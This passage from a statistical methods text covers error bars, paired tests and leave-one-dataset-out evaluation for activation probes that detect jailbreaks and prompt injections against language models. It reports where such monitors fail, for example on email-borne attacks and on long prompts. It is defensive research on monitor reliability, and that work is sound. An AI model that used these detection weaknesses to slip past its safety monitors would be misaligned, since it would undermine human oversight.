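where uᵢ is the difficulty they share and the v terms are specific to one classifier. The paired difference is

Dᵢ = Y_Bᵢ − Y_Aᵢ = (μ_B − μ_A) + (v_Bᵢ − v_Aᵢ),

so uᵢ drops out. If the scores have standard deviations *s*_A and *s*_B across datasets and correlation ρ, the average difference has variance

Var(D̄) = (*s*_A² + *s*_B² − 2ρ*s*_A*s*_B)/K.

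Ignoring the pairing omits the covariance term. When both standard deviations equal *s*, the variance of the average difference is 2*s*²(1 − ρ)/K, which is smaller than the variance of either classifier's average when ρ is above one half.

Pairing doesn't help if ρ is zero, and it widens the interval if ρ is negative. ρ can be negative when B is A with a lower threshold. B then gains accuracy on all-malicious datasets and loses it on all-benign ones, so the differences vary widely even though the two classifiers rank every prompt identically.

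### Adding an instruction before the probe reads the prompt

David and Fomin used paired comparisons to find out which part of an appended instruction helps a probe. They ran LODO with three language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B) on 13 benchmarks of jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chat, using up to 2,000 prompts from each benchmark. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it does not affect the reply to the user.

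The table shows the average change in shared-benign AUC over the nine benchmarks with attacks, in percentage points, compared with no added text:

| Text added after the user's message | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| A request for a decision, in prose | +2.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
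| Classify by grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Classify by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

David and Fomin conclude that asking for a classification matters more for ranking than naming the right classes. The meaningless labels did about as well as the meaningful ones on Llama and Gemma. But wording still matters, since the scores for two equally irrelevant criteria, grammar and length, differ by 3.6 points on Llama, almost as much as the best gain in the table.

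Compared with no instruction, the instruction that named the real classes (malicious/benign) raised recall on Llama by 19.6 points at a 1% false positive rate, while the A/B version lowered it by 8.4 points.

The Llama results show how much pairing can help. Without an instruction, the nine AUCs have a mean of 89.7 and a standard deviation of 7.0. With the malicious/benign instruction, the mean is 93.6 and the standard deviation is 4.6. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.80. Treating them as independent gives the 3.8-point gain a standard error of 2.8 points. Pairing them by dataset reduces it to 1.4, which is also lower than the standard errors of the two means (2.3 and 1.5).

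Part of the difficulty does not cancel, because the instruction helped most on datasets where the probe was weak to begin with.

### Three tests across datasets

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) is the standard guide to comparing classifiers on the same datasets. In the tests it recommends, the sample size is the number of datasets, regardless of how many prompts each one contains.

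The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, *s*_D/√K, where *s*_D is the standard deviation of the differences, and compares the result with a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Demšar considers it unsafe for three reasons:

- Differences on different datasets may not be comparable. Raising AUC from 98 to 99 removes half of the ranking errors, while raising it from 80 to 81 removes a twentieth.
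- With fewer than about 30 datasets, the differences need to be roughly normal, and a small sample cannot show whether they are.
- A single outlier can inflate the standard error and hide a real difference.

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead. It works as follows:

1. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs.
2. Add up the ranks of the positive differences and, separately, those of the negative ones.
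3. Find how often random signs would make the smaller sum at least as small as the one observed.

Demšar's example uses 14 datasets to compare a decision-tree program's AUC with and without tuning. The positive ranks added up to 93 and the negative ranks to 12. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so the improvement from tuning was significant.

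For the malicious/benign instruction on Llama, only Jayavibhav got worse. Its drop of 1.9 points is the fourth-smallest change, so the negative ranks add up to 4. Nine differences have 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of signs, and in seven of them the negative ranks add up to 4 or less. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2 × 7/512, or 0.027.

The sign test counts only how many datasets improved. It ignores the sizes of the differences, which gives it less power but also prevents one extreme dataset from dominating the result. Eight improvements out of nine give a p-value of 20/512, or 0.039.

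David and Fomin's per-dataset AUCs allow all three tests for the malicious/benign instruction:

| Language model | Average gain | 95% paired t interval | Datasets improved | p, t-test | p, Wilcoxon | p, sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.8 points | 0.5 to 7.1 | 8 of 9 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Qwen | 0.6 points | −1.0 to 2.1 | 6 of 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma | 3.2 points | 0.7 to 5.7 | 8 of 9 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
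| Average of the three | 2.5 points | 0.9 to 4.2 | 9 of 9 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Demšar assumes that different datasets provide independent measurements. That assumption is reasonable when researchers train and test a model separately on each dataset, but LODO folds share most of their training data. Nadeau and Bengio's correction for that overlap would widen the Llama interval to between −0.6 and 8.2 points, which includes zero, and the interval for the three-model average to between 0.3 and 4.8 points.

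### The smallest possible p-value

If the instruction had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The most extreme results are nine gains or nine losses, so the smallest two-sided p-value that nine datasets allow in a Wilcoxon or sign test is

2/2⁹ = 2/512 ≈ 0.004.

For K datasets it is 2/2^K, so six is the smallest number that can reach the 5% level, and only if all six agree.

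This floor matters when researchers make many comparisons. Comparing each of seven instructions with no instruction on three language models gives 21 comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons, so each would need a p-value of at most 0.0024. Neither test can produce a p-value that low with nine datasets, however large the gain, so at least ten are needed.

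A p-value at the floor also doesn't show how large an effect is. At a false positive rate of 1%, naming the real classes raised recall over the A/B version by about 28 points on Llama and by 6.6 points on Gemma. Both improvements have the same one-sided p-value of 1/512, or 0.002, because recall rose on all nine datasets for each model.

### Twenty-seven comparisons on nine datasets

David and Fomin give the minimum p-value of 0.004, warn that tests of a single instruction on a single model have limited power, and do not base their claims on those tests. They rely partly on a sign test over all 27 combinations of model and dataset, 22 of which improved, and report a p-value below 0.001. That value is one-sided, and the two-sided value is 0.0015.

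The sign test assumes 27 independent trials, but each dataset appears three times, once for each language model. If the three models always improved or worsened together on a dataset, chance improvements on all nine datasets would count as 27 successes. The test would give a p-value of about 1 in 67 million, when the correct value is 1 in 256.

The actual dependence looks much weaker. Across the nine datasets, the gains on Llama and Gemma correlate at 0.36, those on Llama and Qwen at 0.17, and those on Qwen and Gemma at −0.30. Treating all 27 gains as independent gives the average gain a standard error of 0.68 points, and clustering by dataset raises it only to 0.73. Nine datasets are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but there is no sign that using the same datasets for all three models greatly exaggerated the evidence.

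A simple test clustered by dataset averages each dataset's gains over the three models, then counts each dataset once. All nine averages are positive, which gives a p-value of 0.004, the minimum possible with nine datasets. The result still supports the conclusion that the instruction helps on average, although one more dataset with a loss could have weakened that support noticeably.

Clustering matters more in a stricter comparison by David and Fomin. Any added text can change where and how the probe reads the prompt, so they also compared the classification instructions with the neutral request to read carefully. The classification instructions did better in 38 of 52 comparisons, with a reported p-value of 0.0006. Two instructions, three models and the same nine datasets would give 54 comparisons, but one run with the neutral text is missing, which removes two. After averaging within each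 dataset, the classification instructions did better on eight datasets and worse on one, and the two-sided p-value rises to 0.04. For Qwen, the malicious/benign instruction did better than the neutral text on only four of nine datasets, and David and Fomin do not claim a benefit over neutral text for that model.

The comparison also included four more complex probe designs, which combine activations from many positions in the prompt. Adding text gave better results than adding none in 110 of the 120 combinations of probe design, added text, model and layer. This is good evidence that the benefit does not depend on one type of probe. It adds little evidence about whether the benefit extends to new kinds of attack, because every combination uses the same nine datasets.

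Even the nine averages are not fully independent, since every AUC uses the same benign prompts. An instruction that lowered the scores of the harmless requests from Dolly would raise all nine AUCs. An evaluator could check for this by removing one benign source at a time from the shared set and recomputing the gains.

More power requires more datasets. For a paired t-test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average gain of Δ, the number of datasets should be roughly

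K ≈ 7.8(*s*_D/Δ)² + 2.

The Llama gains have an *s*_D of 4.3 points, so detecting a 3.8-point gain would take about 12 datasets and detecting a 2-point gain about 39. Averaging over three models reduces *s*_D to 2.2 points, so detecting a 2-point gain would then take about 11 datasets. Each additional model would help less, because averaging cannot remove any part of a dataset's gain that all models share.

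### When two classifiers are almost the same

Pairing usually gives the smallest standard errors when two classifiers are nearly alike, but recent theory shows that intervals from cross-validation can fail in exactly this case. The central limit theorem that Bayle and colleagues proved in 2020 requires a stable training procedure. When it is applied to a comparison, the loss in the theorem is the difference between two classifiers' losses on the same example. Stability then depends on the ratio

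*r* = *n*γ/σ².

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and σ² is the variance of the loss difference across test examples, after averaging that difference over training sets. Replacing one training example changes how the loss difference varies between test examples, and γ is the average square of that change. The theorem requires *r* to approach zero. As two classifiers become more alike, σ² shrinks, so a small γ is no longer enough to meet this requirement.

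Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, proved that this can fail even in a very simple setting. They compared two versions of the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets small ones to exactly zero, with slightly different penalties. Each version is stable on its own, but for the difference between them, σ² shrinks like 1/*n*² while γ shrinks no faster than 1/(*n*²√*n*). The ratio *r* therefore grows at least as fast as √*n*, so more data makes the problem worse.

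The problem comes from features with no real effect. The two versions set a coefficient to zero at slightly different cutoffs. If both keep it, their estimates differ by about 1/*n*, and if both set it to zero, they don't differ at all. Replacing one training example moves a coefficient from one case to the other with a probability of roughly 1/√*n*. The average squared change in the difference between the estimates is then about 1/*n*² × 1/√*n*, which is the rate in the theorem.

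In simulations with ten features, six of them irrelevant, intervals for a single Lasso model had accurate coverage, but intervals for the difference between two models were much too narrow, even with 100,000 observations. Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without deleting them, did not have this problem. Bayle and colleagues make no claims about other algorithms and leave open whether an unstable comparison always produces invalid intervals.

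David and Fomin's main probe uses the same type of penalty as ridge regression, which is mildly reassuring. However, they measure AUC rather than squared error, and the observations in LODO are a few very different datasets. Applied to datasets, the condition requires that replacing one training dataset typically change the gain on a held-out dataset by much less than *s*_D/√K. This threshold is 1.4 points for the Llama gain, but only 0.5 points for the difference between the A/B and malicious/benign instructions. David and Fomin report that those two instructions are equivalent to within 2 points on Llama (p = 0.004), and this result, though it looks precise, would be the easiest to overturn. Nobody has measured whether their comparisons meet the condition.

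Bayle and colleagues offer a safer interval that requires only that each classifier be stable on its own. The evaluator computes a 97.5% interval for each classifier, L_A to U_A and L_B to U_B. The interval for B minus A then runs from L_B − U_A to U_B − L_A and has at least 95% coverage in large samples. It ignores the correlation between the classifiers, so it can be very wide. For the two Llama averages, the interval built from t intervals runs from about −7 to +14 points, while the paired interval runs from 0.5 to 7.1.

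### Error bars over random seeds

Some comparisons hold the datasets fixed and measure a different kind of variation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed on Gemini. They trained mostly on short prompts and measured nine error rates, most of them under deliberate changes in the data:

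| Error | Kinds of test data |
|---|---|
| False alarms (4 rates) | Ordinary short requests; harmless security questions; harmless conversations about security; very long prompts from ordinary coding traffic |
| Missed attacks (5 rates) | Short attacks; attacks spread over a conversation; attacks inside very long prompts; known jailbreaks; attacks rewritten as stories |

The test error is a weighted average of these rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on security questions.

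Kramár and colleagues' probes are small neural networks whose results depend on the random seed. For each design, they trained 100 probes with different seeds and reported the test error of the one with the lowest validation error. To compare two designs, they resampled the seeds, repeated the selection and recorded how often one design beat the other.

Their selected probe computes attention-weighted averages over short stretches of text and uses the highest one. It beat two linear baselines in every resample and an ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of them, so they report that it significantly outperforms these baselines. They also compared it with a design found by AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them. Their probe beat that design in only 51% of resamples, and they report no significant difference.

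A frequency of 99.6% means that the selected design would almost certainly win again if the researchers retrained both designs with new seeds and tested them on the same prompts. The resampling never changes the kinds of test data. By contrast, the variance in O'Connell and Speiser's theory of cross-validation covers new datasets and new splits but not new seeds.

The selected probe had a lower error rate than the attention probe on only five of the nine kinds of data. Almost all its advantage comes from attacks inside very long prompts, where it missed 3% and the attention probe missed 88%. On harmless conversations about security, it raised false alarms 11.5% of the time and the attention probe 3.3%. Even the linear probe that lost to the selected probe in every resample had a lower error rate than the selected probe on two of the nine.

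The new design was meant to handle long prompts, so its large gain on them is a success. But the nine kinds of data were chosen deliberately, and some share material. For example, Kramár and colleagues created the known-jailbreak test set by applying a list of jailbreaks to prompts from the short-attack test set. It is therefore unclear what population a sign test or Wilcoxon test on the nine rates would describe.

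The ranking also depends on how the average weights different errors. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1 and later raised it to 5. This increased the selected probe's weighted error from 0.88% to 2.6% and the attention probe's from 0.94% to 3.5%, widening the gap between them. The change also moved Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, from eighth place to first.

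In their appendix, they explain that the error bars for probes and for language models measure different things. A probe's 95% interval shows how much its test error would vary if they trained and selected from another 100 seeds, but it leaves out the noise from finite test sets. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash includes only that noise, because they ran the model once with settings that make its output deterministic. They compute this interval from the binomial variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for each test set, keeping the test sets and their weights fixed. Overlap between a probe's interval and a language model's is therefore hard to interpret, and neither interval includes variation across kinds of data.

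Kramár and colleagues suggest that finding the best design would require more seeds or a larger evaluation set. More seeds would make the frequencies more precise, and more prompts of the same nine kinds would reduce test-set noise, but neither would show how the designs compare on a tenth kind. They provide some evidence on that question from public text-classification tasks with another language model, where training and test data came from the same distribution. The ordinary attention probe did at least as well as the selected design on all nine tasks they list.

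## Model selection and error bars in domain-generalization benchmarks

Researchers who compare image-model training methods on held-out sources have found that the rule for choosing the final model can affect results more than the method does. The same problem arises when an evaluator uses LODO scores to pick a probe's layer or threshold.

### DomainBed

In domain generalization, a model has to work on a new domain without having seen any examples from it, even unlabelled ones. The standard test is LODO with very few domains. The PACS dataset, for example, has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four domains: art, cartoons, photos and sketches.

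By 2020 researchers had published dozens of specialised methods for this task, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. Some did not explain how they chose hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) fixed before training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a testbed called DomainBed to compare methods on equal terms, and described it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Its first version had seven image datasets with three to six domains each, and nine algorithms. One was plain training, which pools all the training domains and minimizes the average loss. The other eight included Group DRO, domain-adversarial training, invariant risk minimization (IRM) and CORAL. IRM learns features for which the same classifier works best in every domain, and CORAL makes the features' means and covariances similar across domains.

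For each algorithm and held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings and chose among them by three rules:

- **Training-domain validation:** reserve 20% of each training domain and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the reserved images.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation:** hold out each training domain in turn, choose the settings with the best average, and retrain on all the training domains.
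- **Test-domain validation:** choose the model with the highest accuracy on a sample from the held-out domain itself. This is an "oracle" rule for reference, since a real user has no such labels.

| Selection rule | Plain training | Best specialised method | Worst specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
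| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

No method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any model-selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not think this refutes earlier work, because some published methods might also improve with a larger network and better tuning.

The model-selection rule can greatly affect results on Colored MNIST, a dataset of red and blue handwritten digits. Colour predicts the label in a similar way in two of its domains and in the opposite way in the third. IRM beat plain training by 11.7 points (70.2% to 58.5%) under test-domain validation but was 0.2 points behind under training-domain validation. A paper that used only test-domain validation would have reported a large improvement that nobody could reproduce without labels from the new domain.

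Leave-one-domain-out validation did poorly mostly because of Colored MNIST. Plain training scored 3.2 points lower on average with leave-one-domain-out validation than with training-domain validation, but only 0.8 points lower when Colored MNIST was excluded. Colored MNIST has three domains, so once one is held out for testing, the inner loop trains on one of the remaining two and validates on the other. The meaning of the colours may be reversed between those two, so the validation score is a poor guide to how a model trained on both will perform.

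### What the plus-minus figures cover

DomainBed reports a standard error with each accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz calculated it by repeating the entire study three times with new hyperparameter draws, starting weights and data splits. This is more thorough than changing only the random seed, because one method can also beat another through a lucky hyperparameter search. But all three repetitions used the same domains.

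Plain training scored 85.7 ± 0.5% on PACS. Its accuracy was 88.1% on art, 77.9% on cartoons, 97.8% on photos and 79.1% on sketches, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the four domains. If these domains were independent draws from a population, the standard error would be 4.6 points, about nine times the published 0.5, and the t interval would run from 71% to just over 100%. The published ±0.5 is appropriate for a claim about these four styles, and it is hard to say what larger population they would represent.

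Comparing methods domain by domain removes much of this variation. CORAL differed from plain training by −0.4, +1.3, −0.2 and +0.3 points on the four PACS domains, which gives a paired t interval from −1.0 to +1.5. With only four domains, however, even a method that wins on all of them gets a two-sided p-value of 12.5% from a sign test or Wilcoxon test. If we instead treat DomainBed's seven datasets as the independent units, CORAL's average lead is 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to +0.8. This is consistent with the conclusion that no method was clearly better, but it does not rule out a gain of 0.8 points.

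### Other ways to define a domain

Treating domains as random draws from a population is more plausible for some later benchmarks. WILDS, published in 2021, includes tissue slides from different hospitals, satellite images from different times and places, and wildlife photos from different camera locations. Each hospital or camera location is one of many similar units, so a researcher can at least say what the population is.

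In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) defined domains by context. They collected about 232,000 photos of 80 kinds of object in ten shared contexts, such as grass, water and dim light, and added ten more contexts specific to each object. They call leaving out one domain at a time a compromise forced by the small number of domains in older benchmarks. With ten shared contexts, they could train on six and test the same model on the other four.

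In one such test, plain training scored between 73.3% and 81.0% on the four new contexts. All four scores came from one model, so their spread does not include differences between training sets, whereas the spread under LODO does. Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy across retraining seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points on NICO++, compared with 0.8 on PACS. Error bars based on repeated runs can therefore be very small even when performance varies by several points between domains.

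Domains can be defined without source labels. In *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization*, Thomas, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) assume that a "mother" distribution generates the domains, which formalizes the random view, but they discard the labels and cluster the training images by their features. Clustering prompts similarly might reveal related safety datasets that documentation does not connect. The clusters would not be independent draws, so counting them as separate observations in a standard error would need its own justification.

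### Whether the held-out domain is still unfamiliar

Holding out a domain tests generalization only if the model has not already learned about that domain elsewhere. Many image classifiers now start from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. Those images probably include sketches, cartoons and most other benchmark domains. Son and colleagues, who found that the domains within standard benchmarks cluster together, also tested how much this earlier exposure matters.

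In one study, researchers fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and tested it on 33 other datasets. They rated each dataset by how much its images and class names differed from ImageNet's. Accuracy after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.76 with this rating, so the model tended to do worse on datasets less like ImageNet.

In a second experiment, they tried to make CLIP forget the domains in DomainNet, one of the DomainBed datasets. They trained it until DomainNet images were hard to distinguish from random noise, while also training on ordinary captioned images to preserve its general ability. They then fine-tuned the altered model on ImageNet with several methods:

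| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet photos | ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.8% | 52.6% |
| Wise-FT, designed for robustness | 72.9% | 43.0% |
| MIRO, designed for robustness | 74.1% | 33.2% |

The two robust methods try to preserve what the pretrained model knows. They helped on familiar photos, but on renditions they did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning once CLIP had lost some of that knowledge. Forgetting also did some general damage, as average accuracy on the 33 datasets, before any fine-tuning on ImageNet, fell from 51.1% to 45.5%, while a control trained only on the captioned images scored 49.7%. Because of this damage, the reversal is only suggestive of how these methods would perform on a domain that CLIP had never seen.

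Probes for safety classification have the same weakness, because leaving HarmBench out of a probe's training data does not remove it from the pretraining data of the language model whose activations the probe reads. LODO controls only the probe's training data, so public datasets may be easier for the probe than new attacks would be.

### Newer rules for choosing a checkpoint

A training run saves many checkpoints, or copies of the model at different stages, and someone has to choose one without labels from the new domain. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the checkpoints within half a percentage point of the best validation accuracy on the training domains, then choosing the one whose predicted probabilities best fit the validation data.

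Liu and colleagues developed the checkpoint-selection rule on PACS and tested it on 360 training runs from two other datasets. The rule gave better predicted probabilities on the held-out domain than choosing the most accurate checkpoint. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50. They computed that interval by resampling training runs, but the 360 runs used only eight held-out domains, with 45 runs on each. Resampling whole domains could give a much wider interval.

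Liu and colleagues also proved that no rule based only on the training domains can always choose the best checkpoint. Suppose two checkpoints disagree about one input. A new domain could consist entirely of that input, and the correct label could match either checkpoint's answer. A selection rule therefore needs an assumption about how new domains resemble old ones.

In a separate comparison, they found that leave-one-domain-out validation chose better-calibrated checkpoints than their own rule did, meaning that predicted confidence was closer to actual accuracy. Accuracy itself did not clearly differ. Better calibration could matter for safety classifiers, whose scores often shift on a new source.

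### When held-out scores stop being held out

An evaluator who runs LODO for several configurations and reports the best one introduces a bias:

1. Each configuration's average is its true performance plus noise from the particular datasets in the benchmark.
2. The evaluator chooses the configuration with the highest average.
3. A high average can come from good true performance or favourable noise, so the winner's noise tends to be favourable.
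4. The evaluator reports the same average as an estimate for new data, where that luck will not recur.

No fold's model was trained on its held-out dataset, but the configuration was chosen using all the held-out datasets. This introduces the same bias whether the choice concerns the layer, the regularization strength or the threshold.

If J configurations are equally good and the noise in their averages is independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the highest average is expected to be too high by σ times the expected maximum of J standard normal draws. Here σ excludes the difficulty of the shared datasets, which shifts every average equally and so does not affect which configuration is selected.

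Fomin's results for seven combinations of layer and token position on Llama-3.1-8B make it possible to estimate σ. After subtracting each dataset's average difficulty and each configuration's average performance, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 9.6 points. Dividing by √17 gives a σ of 2.3 points for the macro-average. The optimism is then as follows:

| Configurations tried | Average optimism if σ = 1 point | Average optimism if σ = 2.3 points |
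|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 7 | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 5.8 points |

The best of the seven configurations had a macro-average of 81.4%, which is 2.6 points above the mean of all seven. If all seven were equally good, noise alone would put the highest score about 3.1 points above the mean on average. The scores therefore provide no clear evidence that any of these configurations would do better than the others on new datasets. The 3.1-point figure is rough, because most of the noise comes from BIPIA and LLMail, and neighbouring layers have similar scores.

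Choosing a different configuration for each dataset would be even worse. Taking the highest of the seven scores on each dataset raises the macro-average to 85.8%. This is the LODO version of DomainBed's oracle rule, and no operator could apply it without labels from the new source.

To compare four language models, Fomin chose each model's layer and token position by its aggregate LODO accuracy. This probably makes the LODO AUCs somewhat too high for the models other than Llama. The Llama results are less affected because they come from the last layer, which Fomin treats as a default, although layer 27 scored slightly higher (82.3% versus 81.8%, weighted by dataset size). Inflated LODO AUCs would make the gap between cross-validation and LODO look smaller than it is, so the selection does not undermine Fomin's main finding. It does make small differences between the language models harder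 to interpret.

Choosing a classification threshold carries the same risk. Fomin's pooled predictions had an F1 score of 0.848 at a threshold of 0.01 and 0.793 at the default of 0.5, but the 0.01 threshold was chosen using those same predictions. Fomin kept 0.5 for the main results.

### A nested leave-one-dataset-out loop

Nesting keeps the test dataset out of the choice:

1. Set aside one dataset, Dᵢ.
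2. Run LODO on the other K − 1 datasets for every configuration.
3. Choose the configuration with the best inner average.
4. Train it on all K − 1 datasets and score it on Dᵢ.
5. Repeat for every dataset and average the scores.

The result estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the selection step. The chosen configuration can differ from fold to fold. To deploy a classifier, the evaluator would run ordinary LODO on all K datasets to choose one configuration, then train it on all of them.

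As in nested cross-validation, the inner loop needs only one model per configuration for each pair of datasets, a saving that Liu and colleagues also used with image domains. The number of model fits is therefore

J × K(K − 1)/2 + K.

With seven configurations and 17 datasets, this requires 7 × 136 + 17 = 969 fits, compared with 119 for ordinary LODO. At five minutes per fit, they would take about 81 hours on one machine, or much less in parallel. That much computation is manageable for logistic regression but could be prohibitive for a detector that requires fine-tuning a language model.

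An approximation that takes less compute uses scores the evaluator already has. For each dataset, the evaluator picks the configuration with the best average on the other 16 and records its score on the one left out. In Fomin's results, layer 27 at the last token of the user's message has the highest weighted accuracy, and it is still selected when any dataset except LLMail is left out. When LLMail is left out, the last layer at the final token of the prompt is selected instead. That configuration catches 29.1% of LLMail's attacks, while layer 27 catches 84.0%. Selecting configurations this way lowers the weighted accuracy from 82.3% to about 77.1%.

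This five-point drop comes entirely from one dataset, so it is a very imprecise estimate of the bias. The estimate is also not fully nested, because the models behind the other 16 scores trained on LLMail. Still, it shows how an evaluator using a benchmark without email attacks could have chosen a configuration that misses most of them.

Evaluators who cannot run nested selection can fix the configuration in advance or choose it on datasets they will not use for testing. Training-domain validation, which did best in DomainBed, also avoids using the held-out dataset, but it would probably not help much here because cross-validated AUC was close to 1 for every language model in Fomin's comparison.

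### Seven attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven methods for reducing a probe's dependence on particular datasets, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B:

| Method | What it does | Change in LODO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Penalizes a network for encoding the source | +0.4 points |
| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
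| Inverse-size weighting | Gives every dataset the same total weight in training | −1.0 points |
| Inverse-square-root weighting | Reduces the influence of large datasets less strongly | −0.5 points |
| Category weighting | Balances the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and benign prompts within each dataset | 0.0 points |
| Shortcut deletion (Gemma) | Removes 22 sparse-autoencoder features that depend on particular datasets | +0.7 points |

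The subspace projection result looks the most precise. Fomin also removed 16 random directions in each of ten runs, and accuracy hardly changed. The difference in accuracy between the targeted and random projections has a 95% interval of 1.63 to 1.78 points. The width of that interval matches the variation among the ten random projections with the datasets held fixed. The difference is good evidence that the directions identifying a dataset also carry information about harm in this benchmark.

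The uncertainty is much greater for performance on new datasets. Projection raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. These two changes would give the weighted average a clustered standard error of about 2.2 points even if the other 15 datasets contributed no variation. The overall change of −1.75 points is smaller in size than this standard error, so projection could plausibly help on average in a different collection of datasets.

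The results for domain-adversarial training are similar. It gained 13 points on BIPIA and lost 9 on Mosscap, which implies that its average gain of 0.4 points has a standard error of at least 2 points.

Fomin does not give changes by dataset for shortcut deletion. A paired t interval over 17 datasets would exclude zero for an average gain of 0.7 points only if the standard deviation across datasets were less than 1.4 points. By comparison, the differences between layers 27 and 31 on Llama have a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The gain is also the best of seven attempts. If no method had any effect and each average had a standard error of only 0.5 points, the best would still show a gain of about 0.7 points.

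Shortcut deletion also has a selection problem. Fomin compared a classifier trained on all the datasets with each fold's model, and counted a feature as a shortcut if its weight fell by more than half when at least one dataset was left out. Each held-out dataset therefore influenced which features were deleted before it was used as a test.

None of the seven methods came close to closing the gap on these datasets. This conclusion does not depend on error bars for new data, and it agrees with DomainBed, where domain-adversarial training averaged 0.6 points below plain training under training-domain validation. The order of the seven methods is much less certain. Any of them could still have a small average benefit or harm on new data, and computing paired intervals would require the changes on each dataset.

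## Which claims about robustness the results can support

An average accuracy of 80.6% on held-out datasets could serve as evidence for at least five claims about Fomin's probe. From weakest to strongest, they are:

| Claim | Premises | Evidence it needs | Where leave-one-dataset-out evidence stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does well on these datasets | The labels are right, and no test data influenced training or model selection | A score for each held-out dataset, with an interval for test-set noise | The scores belong to the fold models, not the final one |
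| It does well on average over datasets like these | The datasets represent a named population, and the interval allows for their dependence | An interval with datasets as the units | One set of scores cannot reveal the covariance between folds |
| It does well on most further datasets like these | New datasets arise in the same way as the old ones | A standard fixed in advance, and a prediction interval or a count of passes | A few dozen datasets cannot show that failures are rare |
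| It does well on real deployment traffic | The test data match the traffic in content, format and share of attacks | A labelled sample of the traffic | The benchmark contains none of the traffic |
| It holds up against people who adapt to it | The testers search for weaknesses about as hard as real attackers would | Attacks designed against this classifier | Nobody wrote the prompts to evade this classifier |

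The probe's average over the 17 datasets is 80.6%, and test-set noise makes this uncertain by only half a point, so the evidence for the weakest claim is precise. Whether 80.6% counts as doing well is a judgement, and the probe missed more than half of HarmBench's requests. The interval for the average over similar datasets is wider, at 72% to 89%, or 68% to 93% with Nadeau and Bengio's allowance for shared training data.

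Whether the results support a claim about most further datasets depends heavily on the accuracy required. The probe reached 80% accuracy on only 8 of 17 datasets, but it reached 70% on 13. If it could reach 70% on only half of all sources, it would do so on 13 or more of 17 about 2.5% of the time, so the scores give some support to the claim that it would reach 70% on more than half. An exact 95% interval for the share of sources where it would reach 70% runs from 50% to 93%. But this calculation treats the folds as independent tests of one classifier, and choosing 70% after seeing the scores makes the evidence look stronger than it is. On a benign dataset, 70% accuracy means flagging 30% of ordinary prompts, which few companies would accept.

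Deployment traffic doesn't quite fit the ordering. A company with one product may get all its traffic from a single source, and a classifier that fails on many public datasets could still work there. Without labelled messages from that source, the company has to consider how its threshold will behave and how rare attacks are, and AUC reflects neither.

### Thresholds on new data

An operator usually sets a threshold by scoring known benign prompts and finding the value that only a small share α of them exceed. The false positive rate stays at α on new data only if the new benign prompts score about the same as the old ones.

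Suppose benign scores on known data are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack scores have mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false positive rate of 1%. On a new source, every score might move up or down by one unit:

| Change in all scores | AUC | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Up by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
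| Down by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |

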